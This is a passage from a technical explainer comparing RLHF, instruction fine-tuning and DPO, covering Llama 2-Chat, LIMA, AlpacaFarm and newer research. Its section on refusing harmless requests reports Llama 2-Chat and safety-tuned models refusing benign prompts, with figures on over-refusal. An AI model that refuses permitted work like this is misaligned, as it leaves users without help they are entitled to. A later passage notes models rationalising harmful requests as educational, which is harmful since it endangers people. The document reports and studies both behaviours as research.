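PPO on the 70B model took 200 to 400 steps of about 330 seconds each, or 18 to 37 hours in total. Each step used 512 answers, so a run needed 100,000 to 205,000 answers. At first, generating answers was about 20 times too slow because the software had split the model's weights across machines. The team fixed this by copying the full set of weights to every machine before each round of generation.

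Touvron and colleagues don't say how many GPUs the run used. Even with 1,000 A100s at $2 an hour each, it would have cost only $37,000 to $73,000. That excludes failed runs, the earlier rounds and the smaller models, but it is still a tiny part of the total cost.

Labels accounted for much of the cost. Meta hasn't published what it paid, so all the figures are outsiders' guesses. Lambert guessed $8 million for the preference data and $20 million to $45 million for the whole project. Interconnects' later post *The state of post-training in 2025* (2025) estimates that everything after pretraining cost $10 million to $20 million, mostly for staff and data. Its comparable estimate for the original LLaMA, which had only some instruction fine-tuning, is far less than $1 million.

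Meta used 3.3 million GPU-hours to pretrain all four sizes of Llama 2, which would cost about $6.6 million at $2 an hour. If Lambert's $8 million estimate is roughly right, the preference labels cost more than the computing for the final pretraining runs. A year earlier, OpenAI had described alignment as inexpensive compared with pretraining. Alignment still used much less computing than pretraining, but the labels seem to have made it expensive for Llama 2-Chat.

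### Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT and Vicuna

Meta's main test used more than 4,000 prompts, some with several turns of conversation. Three raters compared each pair of answers without knowing which model had written which, and rated on a seven-point scale which was better. They were told to prefer the answer that was more helpful "while also being safe and honest".

The 70B model won 36% of comparisons with the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. With about 4,200 prompts, the sampling error on that 3.5-point lead is roughly 2.5 points, so the two models performed almost equally well on this test.

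The result also depended on the models' opening instructions, which are separate from training. Meta first gave ChatGPT the same long instructions about being helpful, respectful and honest that it gave Llama 2-Chat. When Meta removed them from ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose to 44%, and to nearly 49% on single-turn prompts, an increase larger than the original margin between the two models.

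Touvron and colleagues list other limits. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, where Llama 2 was weak. On HumanEval, a programming test, the pretrained 70B model scored 29.9, while GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, scored 48.1. Raters judged only the last answer in each conversation. They also often disagreed with each other, most of all when the models were close, as they were here. Llama 2-Chat did well on factual questions, but sometimes both models had the facts right and raters preferred its style.

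The margins were much larger against open models. The 34B model won more than 75% of the time against Vicuna-33B, which had learned from ChatGPT conversations through instruction fine-tuning alone. This is the paper's closest comparison of RLHF with its cheaper substitute, but the models also differed in other ways. Vicuna was built on the first LLaMA, a weaker pretrained model than Llama 2 (57.8% against 62.6% on the MMLU exam at about this size), and was fine-tuned on different demonstrations. Meta didn't release the 34B model with the others because it had run out of time to test the model's safety.

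A cleaner comparison would be between Llama 2-Chat before and after RLHF. Meta tracked the change with automatic judges. By Meta's own reward models, the chat model overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. Those judges are biased, since the chat model was trained to score well on them or their predecessors. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead was smaller, though the final version still won more than 60% of the time. The rounds of RLHF seem to have improved the model a good deal, but the paper has no human win rate for the final version against the version trained only on demonstrations, a figure OpenAI had published for InstructGPT.

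### Refusing harmless requests

Soon after the release, users found that Llama 2-Chat wouldn't tell them how to make spicy mayonnaise or how to kill a process on a computer. Meta had anticipated this problem and had written 210 prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. One was a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, which the model refused with a warning about cocaine.

To measure how safety data affected refusals, Meta trained versions of the model with different amounts of it, while holding the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000 examples. As the safety data increased from zero to about 100,000 examples, refusals of the borderline prompts rose from 15% to 27%. Refusals of ordinary prompts stayed below about 0.05%. The average helpfulness score didn't change, so it didn't reveal the increase in refusals of borderline prompts.

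Many people blamed RLHF for this. Lambert reported on Interconnects that most popular theories attributed it to too much RLHF. This is plausible because a policy trained for too long against an imperfect reward model picks up that model's mistakes. Meta's rule for PPO may have made things worse, because an answer with a safety score below a threshold got no reward for being helpful. On the safety test set, about one in nine of the answers below that threshold was safe.

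RLHF was not the only possible cause of the needless refusals. The demonstrations also included refusals. Meta also had the model answer risky prompts with an instruction to be safe and responsible, then fine-tuned it to give the same answers without the instruction. The researchers found that this could produce vague answers and needless refusals, and limited it to risky prompts where the safety reward model scored the new answer higher. The opening instructions that Meta supplied for users also contributed, but were not the main cause. In a separate test described by Bocconi University, Llama 2 still refused 14% of safe prompts after the testers removed those instructions.

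### Meta's case for comparisons over demonstrations

Many of Meta's researchers initially preferred training on demonstrations, which give the model something to learn from at every word. By the end of the project they had changed their minds, writing that reinforcement learning had proved highly effective, "particularly given its cost and time effectiveness". This seems to contradict the usual complaint that RLHF is expensive.

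*Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* argues that comparisons can keep improving a model after demonstrations have stopped helping. People write very differently, and a model trained on their demonstrations learns to imitate all of them, including the careless ones. It can't be expected to write better than the best. People vary less when they choose between two answers, so a reward model can learn which answers are bad, and training against it removes them. People can also recognise an answer that is better than anything they could have written, just as they can judge a painting without being able to paint.

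Meta's check of 180 answers fits this well, and so does its safety work. The model was soon writing more detailed safe answers than the average labeller, and Meta stopped collecting safety demonstrations after a few thousand.

The rest of the evidence is weaker. Touvron and colleagues show that low-scoring answers gradually disappeared from one version to the next, but training for a high score should have that effect. The scores also tracked people's quality ratings in a separate check, which makes this evidence somewhat stronger. Touvron and colleagues claim only that people are "arguably" more consistent when comparing answers than when writing them, and Meta's own raters often disagreed with each other. Meta also didn't spend the same money on more demonstrations for comparison.

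Rejection sampling is also training on demonstrations, with the same kind of update, except that the model generates the demonstrations and a reward model selects them. Meta's results, at least up to V4, may show that a good model paired with a good reward model produces better examples than hired people do, more than they show that reinforcement learning beats imitation.

Thomas Scialom, one of the paper's two corresponding authors, went further in 2024, arguing on the Latent Space podcast that RLHF scales better and costs less than writing demonstrations. Interconnects quotes him as saying he would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preferences.

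RLHF can be cheap for Meta and too expensive for a small group mostly because they are comparing it with different alternatives. Meta's alternative was to pay people to write demonstrations. If a demonstration takes ten minutes and a comparison takes three, then at $15 an hour they cost $2.50 and $0.75, and the comparison may improve the model more. A small group can instead download demonstrations, or have a model write them for a cent each, so any human label is relatively expensive.

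Meta also bought far more comparisons than demonstrations, about 51 for every one. Even at those low rates, the comparisons come to about $1.1 million and the demonstrations to $69,000. NVIDIA's much smaller sets suggest that a group could start with far fewer than 1.4 million comparisons, but it would still need a contract, a reward model and people to run the rounds. A group that can't afford these upfront costs can't benefit from the good value per dollar. In *Tülu 3*, a post about the model of that name, Lambert recalls that open groups couldn't afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. He thinks this is partly why the belief that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" lasted longer among them than in the big companies.

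### What a download includes

Meta released the 7B, 13B and 70B models in both pretrained and chat versions. Anyone could use them for research or business, except companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release. A small group could therefore use a model trained with five rounds of RLHF and pay only to run it.

It could also adapt the model cheaply. In the week of the release, Lambert wrote on Interconnects that free software could fine-tune the 7B version on a GPU that Google provides for free, and the 70B version on one A100. He worked for the company that makes the software, but QLoRA and similar methods make his claim plausible.

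The download includes neither the reward models nor the preference data. A group that dislikes the model's refusals, for example, can train the chat model on new demonstrations or start again from the pretrained model, but it can't correct the safety reward model and rerun the last round of RLHF. It also inherits Meta's priorities at the time, which were English and not much code. The preference data might have been less useful to others than it seems, though. Lambert says on Interconnects that his team at Hugging Face once tried to reuse preference data made for one model on another, under a small paid contract, and failed.

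Using Llama 2-Chat to train other models was a legal problem as well as a technical one, because Meta, like OpenAI, restricted training on its models' output. Meta has since dropped that restriction.

### What changed with Llama 3

A year later, Meta still collected human comparisons for Llama 3 but replaced PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new human preference data. In every round, the developers trained a reward model and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 answers to each prompt. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on these answers and other examples, then trained it further with DPO.

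The team tried PPO, but DPO needed less compute for their large models and gave better results, especially at following precise instructions. A team member told Lambert that a simple loop let many people work in parallel, on code or mathematics for instance, and feed their data into the same process. Lambert thinks the team chose DPO mainly for convenience, and still expects the best achievable results to come from methods like PPO.

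Llama 3 also dropped the margin in the reward model's loss from Llama 2, because it stopped helping once there was more data. Labellers often improved the answer they had chosen, either by editing it or by telling the model what to fix, which gave three ranked answers instead of two. Models wrote most of the fine-tuning data, including more than 2.7 million coding examples.

Training on data from a larger model improved the 8B and 70B models a lot, but training the 405B model on its own unchecked answers did not help and sometimes made it worse. For code, Meta got around this by running the programs and keeping only those that passed their tests. Small groups are nearly always in an easier position because they can use data from a model larger than the one they are training.

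Even so, the process remained expensive. In the same 2025 post, Lambert estimates that post-training Llama 3.1 cost more than $50 million and took a team of about 200 people. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning as the centrepiece of recipes from 2025, and a move in 2026 to training many specialist models and merging them into one. Costs have also risen for open groups. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, thinks it cost more than $1 million even though it used DPO and bought no human data.

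## What a model gains and lacks with instruction fine-tuning alone

A well-known experiment supported the belief that instruction fine-tuning is enough. In May 2023, two months after Alpaca, researchers from Meta and three universities fine-tuned the largest LLaMA on only 1,000 demonstrations, and people often liked its answers as much as those of commercial assistants. That same month, a team at Berkeley found that people could like a model's answers without noticing that the answers were wrong.

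### LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If this is true, a small set of good demonstrations should be enough to teach that style and format.

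The researchers took 400 highly rated answers from the Stack Exchange websites, 200 wikiHow articles and 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum. They wrote another 200 demonstrations themselves and took the last 50 from an academic collection. They wanted varied prompts but a uniform style of answer, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers that used the first person or mentioned other posts. They then fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on the set.

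Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, Claude's 46%, Bard's 58% and text-davinci-003's 65%. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer on the other 57% of prompts. LIMA also outperformed a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 demonstrations.

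The comparison with Alpaca's data is the best controlled, because both models started from the same pretrained LLaMA. It suggests that 1,000 careful demonstrations can train a better model than 52,000 quick ones. The result against text-davinci-003 is weaker evidence about RLHF, because OpenAI started from a different pretrained model. Zhou and colleagues also never applied RLHF to LLaMA 65B, so nobody knows how much it would have added.

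Smaller experiments also supported the hypothesis. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers didn't improve ChatGPT's ratings of the model's helpfulness. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training set raised the share of excellent replies in test conversations from 45% to 76%. Such a large gain from so few examples suggests that the model could nearly hold a conversation already.

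ChatGPT's helpfulness ratings may have missed other kinds of improvement, though. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) examined the errors models made in math and multi-step reasoning questions. Style and formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, as Zhou and colleagues would have predicted, but reasoning kept improving with more examples. This may be why developers now fine-tune on a million prompts even though LIMA did well with 1,000.

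*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the hypothesis measurable by using the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with a given model's help. Programs of a few kilobytes were enough to adapt pretrained models to mathematics, translation and instruction following. But strong performance from a pretrained model often required programs of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut the required size to less than a kilobyte. By this measure, the abilities come from pretraining, but many are hard to reach without further training.

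### Separating style from knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers. They used up to 150 million tokens, many from the same website as Vicuna's conversations. Crowd workers compared the models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

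The researchers were surprised, so they also ran tests with fixed correct answers, where a confident tone earns nothing. These were the MMLU exam, the HumanEval programming test, and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Training on ChatGPT's conversations didn't improve the models on any of them. On Natural Questions it made them worse:

| Natural Questions score | No fine-tuning | ChatGPT conversations | 6,000 short factual questions and answers |
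|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on questions like those in the test closed part of the gap, so imitation can work for a narrow task.

The fall from 17 to 10 may overstate how much the model forgot. Natural Questions is scored by exact match, so a model that has learned to chat can lose points for a correct answer that is worded differently. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the conversational training data and the tests. Still, none of the three tests showed a gain in knowledge or skill that would explain the raters' enthusiasm.

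Fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT brought its style much closer to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 81% afterwards. A second answer from ChatGPT itself also used a list 83% of the time, so the imitation was almost perfect in this respect. In one example, the imitation model copied ChatGPT's opening overview, list of differences and closing summary, but its technical explanation was completely wrong. A rater who didn't know the subject would have had to look it up to notice the error.

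Gudibande and colleagues agree with Zhou and colleagues that knowledge comes from pretraining, but they worked with much smaller models, which had less knowledge for fine-tuning to bring out. Moving from a 7B to a 13B model helped more than adding imitation data, so they advised open-source developers to work on better pretrained models. They also accepted that imitation is a good way to avoid paying for demonstrations if the pretrained model is already strong. Recent Qwen models come much closer to meeting that condition than LLaMA 7B did.

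### PPO and instruction fine-tuning on the same model

Unlike those two studies, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained one model, LLaMA 7B, both with and without RLHF. The researchers fine-tuned it on 10,000 of Alpaca's demonstrations and had it write pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. Sixteen crowd workers chose the better answer in each pair, for about $3,000 in total. The researchers then trained a reward model on these choices and used 20,000 more instructions for PPO.

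They also built a cheap simulation of the whole process, with language models replacing the crowd workers as both labellers and judges. The table gives each model's win rate against text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions.

| Training of LLaMA 7B | Human labels and judges | Simulated labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 6.5% | 11.3% |
| Instruction fine-tuning, 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3% | 36.7% |
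| Instruction fine-tuning, 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| Further fine-tuning on the preferred answers only | 37.9% | 36.6% |
| Fine-tuning on answers picked by the reward model | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| Picking the best of 1,024 answers at the time of use | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| DPO | not tested | 46.8% |
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |

With human judges, instruction fine-tuning raised the win rate by 38 points, and PPO added another 11. Instruction fine-tuning alone therefore produced more than three quarters of the total gain. Using 52,000 demonstrations instead of 10,000 brought no further gain with human judges, so in this case at least, more demonstrations of the same kind were no substitute for PPO. OpenAI never tested this on InstructGPT.

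Part of PPO's advantage came from longer answers, which both the crowd workers and the simulated judges tended to prefer. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the fine-tuned model listed five in a single sentence, while the PPO model explained each one. The PPO model scored slightly higher than ChatGPT, but the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. On a similar test without that limit, ChatGPT's win rate was 89% and the PPO model's was 44%. When announcing the project, Dubois and colleagues said they didn't know how much of the improvement was in style rather than accuracy. Human ratings can overstate the gains from RLHF, as they overstated the quality of Gudibande's imitation models.

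The simulation used 13 annotators, each a different combination of an OpenAI model and a prompt. They agreed with the majority of three human labellers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another human. Labelling 1,000 pairs cost $6 instead of the $300 it cost with human labellers. During training, the researchers also reversed a quarter of the labels at random to imitate people's inconsistency. This noise reproduced a problem seen with human labels, where further PPO after a certain point kept raising the reward while people liked the answers less. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt were much more consistent than people's and didn't lead to this decline, so a researcher relying on them might have trained for too long.

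A complete simulated run cost less than $200 and took under 24 hours. About $70 went on labels and evaluation, $63 on training the fine-tuned model and the reward model, and $63 on two hours of PPO with eight A100s. Methods ranked in almost the same order as they did with human labels, so a researcher could use the simulation to choose a method.

However, the $200 didn't buy a better assistant. Human judges gave the PPO model trained on the noisy simulation a win rate of 43%, slightly below that of the fine-tuned model it started from. The PPO model trained on the more consistent GPT-4 labels reached 50%. In 2023, a small group could therefore get about half of PPO's gain without human labels, but only by removing the noise that made the simulation realistic.

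### What imitation can't teach

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compare the quantities that the two kinds of training push down. In slightly simplified notation, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine-tuning}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[A(x,y)\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the model, $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ is whoever wrote the demonstrations, and $A(x,y)$ is the advantage of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning the answers come from the model itself, and a bad answer has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely. Instruction fine-tuning treats every demonstration as equally good and never looks at the model's own answers. If the model tends to invent references, for example, the loss has no term that singles out this habit.

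AlpacaFarm gives some idea of how much it helps to learn from bad answers as well as good ones. Further fine-tuning on only the answers crowd workers preferred lowered the win rate to 37.9%, while PPO with a reward model fitted to both preferred and rejected answers raised it to 55.1%. But another method, which labelled answers as good or bad and fine-tuned on both, did even worse in the simulation. Information about bad answers seems to help only if the training method uses it well.

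The win rates also fit Meta's argument that a model can't be expected to write better than the best of its demonstrations. In AlpacaFarm, text-davinci-003 wrote the demonstrations and was also the opponent. A perfect copy of it would win half the time, and the models with only instruction fine-tuning won less often than that. The PPO model won more than half the time, although its longer answers helped.

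Fine-tuning can even teach a model to make things up. Suppose a demonstration says that a little-known bridge opened in 1931. If the model learned the date in pretraining, the demonstration teaches it to give facts it already has. If it didn't, training still makes it more likely to write "1931", and it may learn to answer other questions by naming a plausible year.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested this by varying the share of demonstrations that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these demonstrations more slowly than the others, but as it learned them, its tendency to give false answers to other questions rose in proportion. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on facts about new people quickly damaged what a model had learned about other people in pretraining. Mixing the old facts back in only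 partly solved the problem.

The danger is greater when a small model copies a large one, because the large model's answers contain many facts that the small one hasn't learned. For this reason, Gudibande and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to imitate a stronger model. Developers might also rewrite the training answers to unfamiliar questions so that they admit ignorance. According to earlier work summarised in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), a model imitates those answers when it is asked other unfamiliar questions, so it should learn to admit ignorance too. But the developer would first have to find out which questions are unfamiliar to the model.

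Reinforcement learning can more directly teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0, a model that is right with probability $p$ scores $2p-1$ on average by answering. Guessing then scores better than "I don't know" only when $p$ is above 0.5. RLHF discourages guessing in this way only if labellers check the facts. If they prefer confident answers, as Gudibande's raters often did, RLHF may reward guessing too.

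### A few hundred safety demonstrations

Groups without RLHF can still teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but instruction fine-tuning doesn't always do so. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 of Alpaca's demonstrations, and the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions.

The researchers then took 2,000 hostile questions from an Anthropic dataset, rewrote them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5 write safe answers, most of which were refusals. Adding only 100 of these to the 20,000 demonstrations made the model's answers less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a substantial improvement. Training with LoRA needed only two GPUs. The model's general abilities hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, it scored 77.2% without safety demonstrations and 77.1% with all 2,000.

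Too many safety demonstrations made the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers tested it with 50 safe prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds. The model trained with 2,000 safety demonstrations, about 9% of its training data, responded to more than half of the prompts with needless caution. It had probably learned to react to certain words rather than to what the user wanted. Meta had the same problem with Llama 2-Chat, so adding RLHF doesn't necessarily solve it.

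Safety training on one kind of request also carried over imperfectly to other kinds. Models trained on hostile questions, such as how to break into a house, were more likely to obey harmful instructions than models trained on instructions to write a guide to doing so. Even without safety training, a model disagreed with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion but argued for it when told to. A developer therefore needs demonstrations that cover several ways of asking. Bianchi and colleagues tested only straightforward requests and expected skilled attackers to get around the training.

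Including 13 refusals in its training data did not make LIMA reliably safe. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with clearly malicious intent. Models trained to imitate ChatGPT learn some of its caution without any special safety data. Gudibande and colleagues found that their models' output became less toxic as they added more ChatGPT conversations to the training data.

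### Does instruction fine-tuning only memorise?

Since 2025, researchers have mostly compared fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on puzzles, mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. The reinforcement learning in this work uses verifiable rewards, so the studies test how well each kind of training generalises but not what human preferences add.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) had a model combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt explained the change. The starting model, which had already had some instruction fine-tuning, solved 11.5% of the test problems. More fine-tuning reduced this to 3.4%, while PPO with the same amount of computing raised it to 15.0%. The gap was far larger in a navigation task, where the model was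 trained to give compass directions and tested with "left" and "right". Fine-tuning cut its accuracy per step from 80.8% to 1.3%, while PPO raised it to 91.8%.

PPO still depended on instruction fine-tuning. Without it, every attempt at the card game failed because the model's rambling answers were impossible to score. A later survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), describes evidence that this first stage helps mainly weak pretrained models and can harm strong ones.

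In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, by answering "up", "down", "left" or "right". When the researchers told the models to use numbers instead, they failed, with an accuracy of 1.3%. Even guessing among a few directions should do better, which suggests that the models were ignoring the new instructions. When the researchers gave the same new instructions but scored the old words as correct, the models did nearly as well as in training. They could still solve the puzzle, but they had learned to disregard the instructions because these never changed during training.

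Lin and colleagues fixed this cheaply by replacing the four directions with different random words in each demonstration, so the models had to rely on the instructions. Adding step-by-step reasoning also helped with larger puzzles, and the two changes together matched or beat reinforcement learning. However, the reasoning came from a model that the researchers had first trained that way, so they didn't entirely avoid the cost of reinforcement learning.

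Stopping too early can also make fine-tuning look worse than it is. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a pretrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass over the data, the model had improved little in other subjects and had become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on a graduate-level science test and from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming. For the same number of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 problems worked better than one pass over 20,000.

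These gains depended on the data and the model. Lower-quality solutions in the training data cut the programming score to 20.4%, and smaller models mostly learned to write at length. The training also made models less safe. They would reason that a harmful request was "for educational purposes" and then answer it.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that earlier comparisons gave reinforcement learning and fine-tuning different amounts of data. In their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while ordinary fine-tuning used one correct solution. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on 12 tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning did less well. When the researchers gave fine-tuning as many solutions as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000,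 it caught up. It did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the solutions came from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model.

About 98,000 of the 138,000 solutions were wrong, but including them helped. This is some evidence against the idea that imitation falls behind mainly because it can't penalise bad answers. Hou and colleagues suggest that a solution with the wrong result can still contain useful steps.

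Matching reinforcement learning in this way mainly saves money for those who download the solutions afterwards. The first developer saves little, because the training takes about as much computation and most of the best data comes from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

A one-line change to the loss may also help. The gradient of $-\log p$ is $-\nabla p/p$, so ordinary fine-tuning gives a token with probability 0.01 a hundred times the weight it would have if training raised $p$ directly. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, cancel this extra weight by multiplying each token's loss by its probability, which improved results in mathematics and programming. Ren and colleagues note that the data in that study was of uneven quality. The change may be most useful with such data, because it reduces the influence of low-probability tokens, some of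 which are mistakes.

### Forgetting earlier skills

Many small groups fine-tune a finished assistant instead of a pretrained model, which risks damaging the skills it already has. Shenfeld and colleagues compared instruction fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with dozens of settings. When the two methods reached the same score on the new task, instruction fine-tuning had usually done much more damage to unrelated skills. Reinforcement learning did very little damage, even without a KL penalty.

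They attribute this to where the training answers come from. A task often has many good answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens those the model already tends to give, while fine-tuning on demonstrations may pull it towards very different ones. The further a model had moved from its original answers on the new task, measured by KL divergence, the more it forgot. This distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a less consistent link, sometimes in the opposite direction, but had only six data points per combination of model and task.

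Penalising bad answers had little effect on forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the model forgot about as little as with GRPO when trained only on its own correct answers, but about as much as with instruction fine-tuning when trained on both good and bad answers from other sources. In another test, fine-tuning on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning preserved old skills as well as reinforcement learning did.

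Developers can reduce forgetting without running PPO. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen assistants with up to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the original model's own correct answers wasn't enough to prevent this, but forgetting fell substantially when the current model wrote new answers before each pass over the data. This method is close to Meta's rejection sampling, and it needs no reward model for tasks with checkable answers.

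Mixing in old training data is simpler still. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of old and new behaviour. In this simplified picture, fine-tuning on new data alone eventually removes the old behaviour, while a training set with 20% old examples keeps it at 20% of the mixture. A hospital adapting an assistant to write discharge letters could take the old examples from a public instruction dataset and pay only for the extra training time.

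## Preference training without reinforcement learning or human labels

In the AlpacaFarm experiment, PPO raised a fine-tuned model's win rate by 11 points, but it required buying human labels and running reinforcement learning. Developers can now avoid each requirement separately. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids reinforcement learning, whether the labels come from people or models. With AI feedback, a language model labels the pairs, and developers can use its labels with either DPO or PPO. Many open developers now combine DPO with AI feedback.

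### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal as PPO, which is to raise the reward without moving too far from the reference model. For one prompt $x$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This is InstructGPT's objective without the term for pretraining text. PPO searches for a good policy $\pi$ by trial and error, but the best policy also has an exact formula. To find it, divide by $-\beta$, which turns the problem into minimising

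$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Next, define a new policy that multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the previous expression gives

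$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right] - \log Z(x)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The first term is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and the first answer scores one point higher, $\pi^*$ chooses the first 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.9% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

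Developers can't use this formula directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a labeller prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for each and cancels. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and making the labellers' choices as probable as possible gives the DPO loss:

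$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log\sigma(s_w - s_l)\big], \qquad s_i = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

Here $s_w$ is the score of the preferred answer and $s_l$ is the score of the rejected one. This is the loss for training a reward model, except that the language model itself provides the scores. An answer's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began.

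### One preference pair with numbers

Suppose that partway through training, with $\beta = 0.1$, a pair has these log-probabilities:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −35 |
| Model in training | −38 | −36 |
| Change | +2 | −1 |

The scores are 0.2 and −0.1, a difference of 0.3. The predicted probability that a labeller picks the preferred answer is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.57$, and the loss is 0.55. Before training, both changes were zero, so the probability was 0.5 and the loss 0.69.

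The model is still about 7.4 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one ($e^{-36}$ versus $e^{-38}$). DPO lowers the loss by changing the two probabilities relative to the reference model, so the preferred answer doesn't have to become more likely than the rejected one.

Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, in proportion to a weight that is $\sigma(-0.3) = 0.43$ for this pair. The weight would be 0.88 if the rejected answer scored two points higher than the preferred one, and 0.12 if it scored two points lower. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

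DPO removes the reward model and the value model. It also avoids generating answers during training, the slowest part of PPO. The loss takes fewer than ten lines of code. For a 7-billion-parameter model, DPO needs 112 GB for the model in training and 14 GB for the reference model, a total of 126 GB, which is half of PPO's 252 GB. Developers can also compute the reference model's probabilities once, before training, because the preference pairs don't change. DPO still needs those pairs, and it normally starts from an instruction-tuned model.

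### DPO against PPO

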